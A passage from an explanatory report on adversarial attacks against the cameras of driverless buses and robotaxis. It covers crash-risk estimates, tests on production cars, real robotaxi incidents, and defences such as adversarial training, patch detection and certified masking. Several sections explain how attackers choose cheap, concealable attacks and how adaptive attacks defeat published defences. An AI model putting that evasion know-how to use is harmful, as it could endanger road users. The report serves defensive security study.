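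A bus accident in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, had a different cause but also involved a safeguard that did not act. On 29 August 2025, a small automated bus carrying 12 passengers and three staff suddenly turned left at about 20 km/h and hit a roadside tree at about 10 km/h. Three people were slightly injured. This type of bus already had Level 4 approval elsewhere, but a driver was on board for this trial. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government (2025), in *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故*, lists three technical causes: the control software read an outdated target position, the system turned the steering wheel abruptly, and the collision-avoidance function did not activate. The first fault had been in the software since its development, but testing missed it before the accident. Engineers later reproduced it in simulation.

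### Putting the chances together

The expected number of crashes is the product of four quantities:

crashes per year = attempts per year × P(the attack changes what the moving vehicle does) × P(the other safeguards fail) × P(someone or something is in the way, too close to avoid).

Each probability applies only to the cases that got through the earlier steps. An attempt is one vehicle meeting the attack once, so if 200 driverless buses a day pass a stop sign with a sticker on it, there are 73,000 attempts a year. If, for illustration, 1% of those attempts made a bus drive past the sign without stopping, the other safeguards failed in 1% of those cases, and someone was crossing in 1% of the remaining cases, there would be about 0.07 crashes a year, or one every 14 years.

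The 1% failure rate for the safeguards holds only if they don't make the same mistake as the camera. If the emergency brake uses the same images, it will nearly always fail when the main system does, and the estimate rises to about seven crashes a year. An operator who tested the brake only when the camera was working would not discover this. In Hachioji, too, the steering was faulty while collision avoidance was inactive.

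These buses would drive past the stop sign without stopping about twice a day, so the operator has a good chance of noticing long before anyone is hurt. If staff remove the sticker after three days, the expected number of crashes falls to 0.0006. Reporting near misses promptly may therefore reduce this kind of risk more than a somewhat better detector would.

The last factor depends on the place. At the NTSB's request, the city of Tempe counted pedestrians on the stretch of road where the woman died and found 66 in a day. If all of them had crossed the road, taking 11 seconds each, someone would have been on it for less than 1% of the day, so the road would nearly always have been clear of pedestrians during an attack at a random moment.

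An attacker who wants to hurt someone can wait until a person is there, or bring the obstacle along. In the ControlLoc attack, the patch is on the car that the victim is meant to hit, so the last factor is close to 1. The printed patch made the software perceive the car as moving out of the lane in 75% of the outdoor videos, and Apollo crashed in 71% of the corresponding simulated runs. If those runs all started from a successful attack, which the paper suggests but does not state, one attempt leads to a crash 53% of the time. This figure applies to a vehicle that relies on cameras and uses a detector the attacker knows completely. An independent brake that works nine times in ten would reduce it to about 5%.

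## Do the attacks work outside the laboratory, and has one caused a crash?

The estimate that one attempt could lead to a crash about half the time assumed that the attacker knows the detector completely. Companies that sell cars or run robotaxis keep their neural networks secret and combine them with other software that researchers seldom have in the laboratory. Only a few groups have tried attacks on such vehicles, mostly on the sign-reading systems of cars with a human driver. Their results are most relevant to driverless buses and robotaxis, which encounter the same signs, and have little relevance to trains.

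### The first tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on the sign reader of a production car, carried out on a track in Israel's Negev desert. The team, from the car electronics supplier Harman, had no knowledge of the sign reader's inner workings. Earlier printed patterns had easily lost their effect when the angle or light changed, and the team was testing some researchers' conclusion that physical attacks posed no threat.

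The researchers used their own neural network to design misleading speed-limit signs. They screened about 1,500 candidates against a second network and printed only some of the most promising. Then they drove laps at 30 to 70 km/h past a mix of altered and ordinary signs and recorded what the car's sign reader reported. About 40% of the altered signs fooled it, although the researchers had first expected fewer than 5% of their attacks to transfer to another system. The signs that worked did so on almost every lap.

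The 40% applies only to signs that had passed the screening, so an unscreened sign would probably work much less often. The figure includes both signs that made the car report a wrong limit and signs that froze the sign reader for about a minute, during which a car at 50 km/h covers more than 800 metres. The researchers counted an altered sign as a failure if the car did not react to it at all, although a car that misses a lower speed limit may drive too fast. The tests measured the limit the car reported, not how the car responded to it.

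Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how stickers on the road misled Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, about where its lane ran, so that the car steered into the oncoming lane. The researchers already had full control of the car's driving computer, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*. A stranger at the roadside would have far less access. Morgulis and colleagues write that nobody had yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving conditions.

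Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. A driverless bus has nobody to do that, and even a driver may not react in time. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver could have reacted.

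### Published attacks on four production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a later and broader study by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, tested four production cars against attacks that had worked on academic sign readers. Of 30 combinations, 28 failed, but on one car an attack hid a stop sign in all three runs.

Three runs are too few to establish how reliable that attack is. An attack that works only 40% of the time would succeed in all three runs about one time in sixteen. But the result shows that an attack developed on academic systems can work on a car that people own.

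The Irvine researchers found a likely reason for many of the failures, a behaviour they call spatial memorisation. Once the car detects a sign, it remembers the sign and its position until it has driven past. Three of the four cars did this. They remember the sign even if the camera never detects it again, unlike the trackers described earlier, which drop an object after several missed detections.

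To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to suppress every detection on the approach. To fake one, a single detection may be enough. Suppose the camera takes n images of the sign and the results are independent. If a pattern hides a real sign in a share p of images, and another creates a false sign in a share q, then

chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach = pⁿ,

chance of getting a false sign accepted = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

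If a car takes 20 images as it approaches a stop sign, a pattern that hides the sign in 90% of images will hide it in all 20 on only 12% of approaches. A pattern that creates a false sign in 10% of images will do so at least once on 88% of approaches. A success rate measured on single images therefore overstates how well hiding attacks work on these cars and understates how well creation attacks work.

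If a designer makes the car gather more evidence before storing a sign, the car becomes less vulnerable to one attack but more vulnerable to the other. The table shows the same two patterns under both rules.

| Detections needed before the car stores a sign | Real sign stays hidden | False sign gets accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12% | 88% |
| Three in a row | 98% | 2% |

Real images are not independent of one another, and a carmaker can choose rules between these two. It can also set different rules for different signs. Accepting a stop sign quickly and a higher speed limit slowly would make the vehicle more cautious, but would also cause more unnecessary stops.

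The Irvine tests could have made hiding a sign look harder than it is in traffic. The researchers drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) and judged the result by what the dashboard displayed, not by how the car moved. At that speed, a camera taking ten images a second records about 180 images over the last 40 metres. At 30 mph (48 km/h) it records 30. A pattern that hid the sign in 98% of images would hide it for the whole approach 3% of the time at 5 mph and 55% of the time at 30 mph. The tests used cars built for human drivers, and a robotaxi may carry better cameras and different software.

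Some researchers have since concentrated on faking signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with the Irvine group, studies patterns that sign-recognition systems read as genuine signs but that look unremarkable to people. After one brief misreading, a car with spatial memory could keep applying a false speed limit of this kind for the rest of the approach.

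Several experiments from 2026 use physical vehicles, but these are research platforms. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* tests attacks on real hardware because of an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues. They found that attacks could make a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time and still fail to change what the vehicle did once tracking, planning and control were running.

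Sun and colleagues, who diverted simulated cars with a changing pattern on the car in front, also tested their method on a physical vehicle. They showed the pattern on a phone screen, and the vehicle followed the attacker's whole planned sequence in both test environments. The small screen suggests a small vehicle or very short distances, so the test was more realistic than a simulation but still very different from an attack on a taxi in traffic.

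### Which attack would someone choose?

An attack can work well but be too awkward for anyone to bother using. In *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) tried to rank attacks by how likely people are to use them in daily life. They collected 56 research papers from 2017 to 2023 on physical attacks against autonomous vehicles' perception and sorted the methods into eight kinds.

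They then listed seven properties that might influence an attacker:

- how much the attacker must know about the system
- how often the attack succeeds
- how well it copes with changes in weather and light
- how easy it is to set up
- how easy it is to conceal
- what it costs
- whether researchers tested it on a component, in simulation or on a whole vehicle

Their first ranking uses only ease of use, concealment and cost. Each property gets a value of 1, 2/3 or 1/3, with 1 being best for the attacker, and the three values are multiplied to give the score.

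| Kind of attack | Ease of use | Concealment | Low cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a real object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Printed patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage covering a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected image | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
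| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

Printed images rank first because anyone can put up a poster of a pedestrian, and passers-by may take it for an advertisement. Patches rank slightly lower because their noise-like patterns look odder. Laser attacks rank near the bottom despite their high success rates. *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, estimates that the equipment would cost about US$10,000, and anyone on the street could see the attacker setting it up.

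The scores are less exact than they look, because Chakraborty and Chen assigned them by their own judgement and acknowledge that finding the real values would require a user study. A score of 1 does not mean that someone is certain to carry out the attack, and the score does not reflect whether the attack works. The ranking is relevant only to the number of attempts in the calculation of expected crashes.

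The method also treats the three properties as independent. Costly equipment is often bulky and hard to aim, so multiplying the values can count the same drawback against an attack three times.

The low score for lasers and infrared lamps already seems out of date. With an infrared set-up costing less than US$50, Zimmer and colleagues changed how cameras read signs. If that set-up gets the best value for cost and the middle value for ease and concealment, it scores 0.44, level with camouflage in third place. This difference doesn't show in the ranking because all lasers and infrared lamps are in one class.

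Including the knowledge an attacker needs in the score would also affect the top of the list. A poster of a pedestrian requires none, while many patch attacks have required full access to the network. If a patch gets 1/3 for this factor, its overall score drops from 0.67 to 0.22, which puts it further behind the poster.

The ranking is also based on an attacker who has little money and wants to stay hidden. A government agency or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford US$10,000 and would care more about success than convenience. A prankster may want to be seen. If concealment is left out, patches tie with printed images for first place, while lasers stay last with 0.11. The order is therefore fairly stable for amateurs but a poor guide to what a determined professional would do.

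The table also omits some simple attacks, because researchers publish attacks that are technically interesting. For example, it does not include traffic cones, which are cheaper and easier to use than most of the things it lists.

### What people have actually done to driverless vehicles

In 2024, Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, stood near the edge of a road in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign, and a Waymo car stopped. This is the closest thing to a public test of a sign attack on a robotaxi. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, records no actual harm.

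Carscoops reported that some viewers objected that the car might have stopped for a pedestrian who seemed about to step into the road. Carr therefore repeated the trick from the footpath, and the cars stopped in three of four tries, according to CarExpert. That result alone is weak evidence, because if Waymo's cars stopped half the time for anyone standing at the kerb, there would be a 31% chance of three or more stops in four tries. A better clue is that a stopped car drove on when Carr hid the shirt, although a proper test would have compared the stop sign with a plain shirt at the same spot.

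If the car did respond to the sign, this was a creation attack by spoofing. The car's recognition may have worked correctly. School crossing guards in the United States hold up stop signs, so a robotaxi that ignored every stop sign on or near a person would be dangerous.

Protesters have preferred to stop driverless taxis with traffic cones. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes how the group Safe Street Rebel stopped both companies' cars as part of a campaign against their expansion. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver, where Waymo began a limited service in September 2026, has been blocking its cars with his own and then surrounding them with cones. Waymo programs its cars to treat cones as the edge of a no-go zone. The man also threw eggs at Waymos on seven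 occasions in October. The company put its costs at about US$2,000, but the district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage.

A cone placed where there are no roadworks is a kind of false message, but the camera correctly recognises the cone. A better detector would not help the trapped car, because a car that ignored cones would endanger road workers. The eggs and the blocking car involve no deception. Other people have simply vandalised robotaxis, setting them on fire, slashing their tyres and spraying them with graffiti.

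Driverless vehicles can fail without an attacker in ways that look much like interference. Motor1 mentions videos in which Waymos froze at junctions, got in the way of emergency vehicles or drove onto level crossings. One of the company's cars also obstructed an ambulance crew in March 2026.

| What happened | Kind of event | Did someone deceive the camera? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a T-shirt, Arizona | Spoofing | Probably |
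| Cones, San Francisco and Denver | Obstruction | No, the cones were real |
| Eggs, fire, slashed tyres, graffiti | Vandalism | No |
| Frozen cars and the blocked ambulance crew | Ordinary failure | Nothing suggests it |

All these incidents involved robotaxis. In none of them is anyone known to have used a calculated pattern against a vehicle in service. In the one case where a car was probably deceived, the deception made it stop rather than drive on.

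### Has a deceived camera injured anyone?

No injury crash in the studies and incidents described here has been traced to a spoofed object or an adversarial input. In 2019, Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the lab's report, but this covers only one company, which had an interest in giving a reassuring answer. A complete search of police files, insurance claims and operators' records could still turn up a case.

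The lack of known cases puts a rough limit on the danger so far. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. If deception caused no injury crash in that distance, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the distance) gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of about 1.1 such crashes per 100 million miles. If investigators would recognise deception as the cause in only one such crash in ten, the limit rises to about 11.

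This limit depends on how often people have tried an attack, which nobody outside the companies knows, so it is almost no help in predicting what would happen if they tried more often. If there had been 20 serious attempts without a crash, the chance of a crash per attempt could still be as high as 14%. If there had been no attempts, the lack of crashes would be no evidence of how dangerous the attacks are.

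Investigators could also miss an attack. Infrared light and projected images leave no trace on the street, and in the vehicle's data a stop sign hidden by an attack may look the same as one the detector missed because of glare. To tell them apart, an investigator would need a reason to suspect tampering and the original camera images, which the operator usually holds. Attacks are even less likely to show up in news reports, because a robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason is no longer very newsworthy.

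### Cruder sabotage or one pattern for a whole fleet?

Sceptics point out that someone who wants to cause harm has easier methods, such as throwing an object onto the road, stealing a stop sign or driving into a vehicle, none of which requires knowledge of neural networks. When the Tesla lane experiment became known in 2019, experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* said it fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. The record so far supports the sceptics, since people who wanted to disrupt robotaxis have used cones, eggs and fire. In Denver, doing so has also carried little legal risk.

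But most of these people wanted to stop or damage a car, or to draw attention to it. Their choices are weak evidence of what someone would do who wanted to cause a crash while far away. Stealing a stop sign could also cause such a crash, but it would affect human drivers too, and somebody would soon report it. A pattern that affects only machines could stay in place for longer because human drivers would still see a stop sign.

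The strongest argument for taking such patterns seriously is that one pattern on a sign works on every susceptible vehicle that passes, whereas cones trap one vehicle at a time and someone has to be there to place them. A defaced sign will mislead only a few human drivers, because they make different mistakes, but vehicles with identical software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. Waymo had about 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Motor1. A city that buys fifty identical driverless buses for a few routes would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

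The tests on production cars partly support this argument. At Harman's test track, the signs that worked did so on nearly every lap, and the Irvine researchers hid a stop sign from one car in every run. Both results suggest that an attack that works on one vehicle will often work on others of the same model with the same software. But 28 of the 30 combinations failed, so a pattern that fools one manufacturer's vehicles may well have no effect on another's.

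Results from simulation are less reassuring. When Sun and colleagues used patterns made for one driving program on two others, every measure of success was at least 70% on the four routes they tried. These were research programs, which may be more alike than the systems of competing carmakers.

A fleet's uniformity also helps its operator. If ten buses in a row misread the same sign, the errors are much easier to notice than ten scattered ones, and the operator can protect all the buses by updating the software once or cleaning the sign. This works only if someone compares errors between vehicles and the first few get past the sign without hitting anyone.

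Attacks that are rare today could spread quickly once someone finds one that works. The hard part is designing the pattern, which anyone with a large printer can then print from a shared file. Cones stopped robotaxis in San Francisco in 2023, and the same simple trick was trapping them in Denver three years later.

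## Which defences make the camera system itself harder to deceive?

If one printed pattern can mislead a whole fleet, the obvious remedy is to fix the software the vehicles share. Researchers have tried training the neural network on attacked images, cleaning each image before it reaches the network, searching for patches, checking whether an object behaves plausibly, and covering parts of the image in turn. Nearly all the tests used road scenes, photographs of pedestrians or everyday objects, so the results are only a guide for trains and trams.

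### Several defences against the same attacks

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared defences on two tasks: estimating the distance to the car ahead with the network from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system sold to the public, and finding stop signs with YOLOv8, a general-purpose detector. They altered recorded images digitally and did not test printed patterns or use a moving vehicle.

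The distance columns show the average error under the strongest attack on that task, which uses many small gradient steps. A positive error means the car ahead seems farther away than it does in the unaltered video. The last column shows the share of stop signs found under an attack with a single gradient step.

| Defence | Distance error, car within 20 m | Distance error, car at 60 to 80 m | Stop signs found |
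|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | 61% |
| Median blurring | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | 75% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.9 m | 0.9 m | 63% |
| Random resizing and padding | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | 70% |
| Training on a mix of attacks | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | 95% |
| Repair with a diffusion model | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 94% |

Random resizing nearly removes the dangerous error at close range but creates another at long range, where a car 70 metres away seems about 50 metres away. A robotaxi with this defence might brake for traffic that is no threat.

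The defences also differ in how much delay they add. Retraining adds none on the road, and simple image processing adds about 20 milliseconds per image. Repairing an image with a diffusion model takes one to two seconds, during which a bus at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres. Chen and colleagues call that delay unacceptable and consider training on attacked images the most practical of the methods they tried.

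### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training makes the network practise on attacks. For every training image, a program searches for the most harmful change within a set limit, and the training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the resulting error. If θ stands for the weights, x for an image with the correct label y, and δ for the change, the aim is to

choose θ so that the average of [the largest error on (x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i] is as small as possible.

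Adversarial training is called a min-max problem because it minimises an error that the attack maximises. If the attack uses ten gradient steps per image, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

The linear signal reader described earlier shows why accuracy on ordinary images can suffer. Its weights' sizes add up to 500 (10,000 × 0.05), so an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.01 can lower its margin for "stop" by 5, from +2 to −3. To keep the right answer under attack with the same starting margin, training would have to bring that sum below 200. The network would then lose many faint clues that help it on ordinary images, because an attacker can also use them to mislead it.

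The loss of accuracy varies with the task. Hou and colleagues found none when they trained networks to recognise the surroundings of high-speed railway lines. In the OpenPilot tests, random noise barely affected the original network's estimates of the distance to a car 60 to 80 metres ahead, but it made the network retrained on a mix of attacks underestimate that distance by 43 metres on average. The retrained network's errors at that range were below 1.5 metres under the three calculated attacks, so the 43-metre error may be a quirk of one test. It still shows why an operator needs to repeat its ordinary tests after this kind of training.

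Training a network against one attack can also leave it more vulnerable to another. When Chen and colleagues trained the stop-sign detector only on the sticker attack, its mean average precision under the single-step attack was 40.8, compared with 72.7 for the detector with no defence. Training on a mix of four attacks raised the score to 88.6, but the test used the same four kinds of attack, so it gives little evidence of how the detector would handle a fifth.

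*PBCAT*, a 2025 paper, uses adversarial training to defend object detectors against attacks that someone could carry out physically. Such attacks are closer to the danger on the street than small changes to every pixel.

### Cleaning the image

Reducing the number of brightness levels looks like a good way to remove small changes. If software rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels on a scale from 0 to 1, the levels are 0.067 apart, and a change of 0.01 usually disappears.

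But it doesn't always disappear. If the pixel values are spread evenly, about 15% of them lie so close to a rounding boundary that the change pushes them over it, and each of those then moves by a full 0.067. In the linear example, 1,500 of the 10,000 pixels change, and the margin shifts by

1,500 × 0.067 × 0.05 ≈ 5,

which is the same shift as without rounding. Rounding makes the attack look different without making it weaker on average. Real networks are more complicated, but this may help explain why the method did so little at close range in the OpenPilot tests.

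Median blurring replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. It removes isolated specks and keeps sharp edges, so it works best against fine, noisy patterns. It is weakest against the broad shapes of patches meant for printing, which are the most likely to work in the street. In the stop-sign test, it barely changed the detection rate under the sticker attack, which was 83.6% with blurring and 83.8% without.

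A diffusion model is a program trained to turn noise into realistic images. To repair a picture, it alternates between making the picture more realistic and bringing it closer to what the camera recorded. This worked well on stop signs, but distant cars tended to look closer after the repair. A distant person on a railway line fills only a few pixels, so an operator would need to check that the repair does not erase the person.

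### Searching for the patch

Other defences look for the patch itself, then cover it or fill it in. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested eleven patch defences on photographs of pedestrians. They made 94 patches using 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, with full knowledge of each detector. The main comparison covered nine of the defences. Without a defence, the average precision for people was 30.7 out of 100. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5 by looking for regions that differ from ordinary images.

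NutNet took about 71 milliseconds per image, during which a bus at 50 km/h travels about one metre. PAD, which uses a large segmentation model to separate patches from their surroundings, scored almost the same but took around 30 seconds, long enough for the bus to travel more than 400 metres.

Finding a patch accurately is not enough to restore detection. The defence NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, but another, NutNet, was better at making people detectable again. In tests using phone photographs of printed patches, a third defence, PAD, sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. On a tram, that error would hide a real pedestrian from the detector.

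The printed-patch tests used 30 patches and 540 images, taken from three, six and nine metres. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera directly, which is how a vehicle would see a sign or a person straight ahead. They did better in bright light. The patches became less effective with distance, as in the road tests.

Patches that look like natural pictures are harder to find because a printed dog or cartoon resembles things that people really wear. These patches are also weaker, and two kinds left the precision in detecting people above 70 even with no defence. But most defences improved the result by only a few points, and SAC, which marks suspicious pixels, made no real difference.

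Training the patch-finder on more varied patches can help a great deal, but the gain depends on the defence. Retraining raised SAC's precision from 4.2 to 71.3 on a pattern missing from its training set, but raised Adyolo's only from 18.3 to 22.4 on the same pattern. An operator therefore can't assume that a larger training set will protect against new patch designs.

### Does the object behave like what it seems to be?

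Software can also check a detection against the physical world. One simple check is size. On level ground, the real height of a standing object follows from its position in the image:

height = camera height × (object's height in pixels) / (distance of its base below the horizon in pixels).

Suppose a bus camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and is mounted 2 metres above the road. If a person standing on the road appears 85 pixels tall, with feet 100 pixels below the horizon, they must be 1.7 metres tall. A 3-metre figure on a billboard 40 metres away, with its feet a metre above the road, appears 75 pixels tall, with feet 25 pixels below the horizon. Someone standing on the road would have to be 6 metres tall to appear that way, so the software can rule out a pedestrian.

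A life-size cardboard figure on the road passes this check. The check also cannot require a normal adult height, because the software would then ignore children. The horizon is not a reliable reference on a slope.

The software can also check whether an object moves as its label suggests. *That Person Moves Like a Car*, a 2023 study by Man, Muller and others cited by Sahu and colleagues, uses this check to find mislabelled objects. If a box labelled "person" travels along the lane at 50 km/h, the label is probably wrong. Motion also helps against attacks that hide objects. A pedestrian in the middle of a lane, 1.5 metres from its edge, needs about a second to walk clear of it. If the pedestrian vanishes from one image to the next, the software can treat the position as occupied for at least that second.

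This also has a drawback, because the software will keep false detections as well. It offers no protection if the detector never found the person. An attacker who shifts a box gradually, as in ControlLoc, may stay within the limits for each step, though a stricter check could still flag a parked car that appears to slide sideways. Repeating stripes are harder to catch, because the false distance they cause can shrink as smoothly as a real one.

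Sahu and colleagues built a detector that compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, across two successive sets. In simulation, it correctly identified all 4,450 test samples, including those with blur, electromagnetic interference or false objects added by computer. It took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics processor. However, the researchers had trained it on the same three kinds of attack and assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector.

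The researchers also tried a method that learns only what normal images look like and flags anything unfamiliar. It separated the blurred images from normal ones, but did not separate images from the other two kinds of attack. Software of this kind can therefore miss attacked images that are too similar to normal ones.

Comparing cameras is most useful when someone disturbs the cameras or the image data. A printed patch is a physical object that all the cameras record and that stays in place from one image to the next, so the detector may find no disagreement between the images.

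### Attackers who plan for the defence

Many of these results come from attacks designed before the defence existed or without regard to it. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account from the start. If a detector gives each image an alarm score, the attacker can

choose δ so that [the score of the wrong class on x + δ] − λ × [the alarm score on x + δ] is as high as possible.

The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the alarm. The alarm usually comes from a neural network too, so the attacker can use its gradient just as they use the main network's.

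Researchers have repeatedly bypassed published defences. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they and Athalye described defences that make the gradient useless to an ordinary attack but leave the network's weakness in place. Rounding pixel values is an example. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. The attacker can leave out the rounding when calculating the gradient, then test the finished image with the rounding switched on.

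Adding randomness to the defence also hinders an attacker only temporarily. If the software resizes each image by a random amount, the attacker can average the gradient over many random sizes. Attackers use the same method to make a printed pattern work from many distances.

Zheng and colleagues tested the patch defences against adaptive attacks, and many failed. SAC was easy to bypass. A smoother patch could defeat LGS, which detects abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. PAD resisted the attacks relatively well. The researchers attribute this partly to the complexity of its segmentation model, which makes the gradient hard for an attacker to use. A better attack might still succeed, and PAD is far too slow for a moving vehicle.

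Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, look for properties that a patch needs to work, such as unusually strong reactions inside the network or a very busy pattern. An attacker who suppresses these properties also weakens the patch, which is a more convincing reason to expect resistance than a gradient that is hard to calculate. But against ordinary attacks, the two defences raised the precision for people only to 56.7 and 58.9, well below NutNet's 76.5. A buyer who expected a capable attacker would therefore choose differently from one who looked only at the ordinary test.

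Physical conditions can make adaptive attacks harder. Sahu and colleagues argue that evading their detector would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background noise would disturb. This is plausible, but nobody can measure the protection until someone tries such an attack.

### Proofs instead of tests

A certified defence avoids the contest by proving that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. Randomised smoothing does this for small changes spread over the whole image. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each and takes the network's most common answer. If σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ the share of copies with the most common answer and p₂ the share with the runner-up, Yan and Yin give the protected distance as

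R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 99% becomes 2.33 and 1% becomes −2.33. The software estimates the shares from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

With σ = 0.25 and shares of 99% and 1%, R is about 0.58, and the guarantee covers only changes smaller than that. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Changing 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each gives a size of 1, which is outside the guarantee. A patch that changes 500 pixels by 0.5 each gives a size of 11.2. Smoothing of this kind therefore offers no useful guarantee against patches, and such a guarantee would need a different proof.

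### Covering a patch without knowing where it is

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, found a way to protect any image classifier against a patch, provided the patch is no larger than a chosen size. They presented the method, called double masking, at a security conference in 2022. Suppose a bus has to read a stop sign, and somebody has put a sticker on it that makes the network answer "speed limit". The software proceeds as follows:

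1. It covers one square of the image and asks the network for a label, then repeats this with 36 different positions of the square. The squares, called masks, overlap so that at least one of them covers the whole sticker, wherever it is.
2. If all 36 answers agree, the software accepts that answer.
3. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority, leaves it in place and adds each of the 36 masks as a second cover. If every answer still agrees with the minority answer, the software accepts it.
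4. If no minority answer passes this test, it accepts the majority answer.

The proof requires the network to output "stop" for the clean image under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker then adds any sticker of the permitted size, a mask that covers it completely makes the image identical to the clean image under the same mask.

The software can't accept a wrong answer in step 2, because the image covered by M still gives "stop" and breaks the agreement. It can't accept one in step 3 either, because M is also among the second masks, and adding it brings back "stop". In step 4, it could accept a wrong answer such as "speed limit" only if that answer had the majority. But "stop", the answer under M, would then be a minority answer, and the software would already have accepted it in step 3, because every second mask added to M also gives "stop". The final answer is therefore always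 "stop", however much the attacker knows about the network and the defence.

To check the condition for one image, a tester runs the network on 666 masked copies, 36 with a single mask and 630 with two different masks. If the network labels even one of them differently, the image gets no guarantee, although an attack on it might still fail.

On ImageNet, the best version of the defence classified 83.9% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without it. For 62.1% of images, it could guarantee the right answer against any square patch covering 2% of the image. On a simpler set with ten classes, the guaranteed share was 96.4%. A sign reader with a few dozen clearly different signs might come closer to 96.4%, but its operator would have to measure this.

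The guarantee covers fewer images as the patch gets larger. It held for 46.1% of ImageNet images with a patch covering up to about 8% of the image, and for 20.5% with one covering up to a quarter. In a smaller test, it held for 63.2% of images against a single 2% patch, but for 45.8% against two separate 1% patches. This matters for road signs because earlier attacks on them used several stickers. A sticker that covers 5% of a sign still covers 5% as the vehicle gets closer.

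The defence is also slow. Although an ordinary image usually needs only the first 36 masks, the default version took 672 milliseconds per image, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres. A faster version with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds, but its guarantee covered only 44.3% of images. Spreading the masked images across several processors would shorten the delay.

The proof also has limits that better hardware can't remove. It doesn't cover infrared light across a whole sign, a blurred camera or a complete fake sign. Testers need the correct label to check the proof's condition, so the guaranteed 62% is a share of test images, and the system on a bus in service can't check whether the sign in front of it is protected. *MRCert* (2026) is meant to fill this gap by certifying images that already contain a patch when a deployed system receives them.

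*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with only one round of masking. The method arranges the masks so that at least k of them cover any possible patch (k is 6 in the main tests). If the masked images produce conflicting labels and one label appears exactly k times, the software accepts that label. Otherwise, it follows the majority. On ImageNet, the paper reports guaranteed correct labels for 75.5% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

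This figure calls for caution because the paper's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that the vote always gives the right label. By the paper's formula, the ImageNet test needs 1,176 masks. Suppose six of them cover the patch and give the correct label, "stop". If the patch makes one more mask give "stop" and the other 1,169 give "speed limit", then "stop" appears seven times. No label appears exactly six times, so the defence returns the majority label, "speed limit". Such a patch may be hard to make, but a guarantee has to exclude it. The number of masks also makes the claimed time saving doubtful in this setting, since PatchCleanser usually needs only 36 on an ordinary image.

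### Why a vanished person is harder to certify

Double masking compares the labels given to different versions of an image, so each version must have a single label. A detector instead returns a list of objects, and an empty list is a normal result for an empty track. If a person appears in the list under one mask but not under another, the software has to work out whether an attack hid them, the mask hid them or they were never there.

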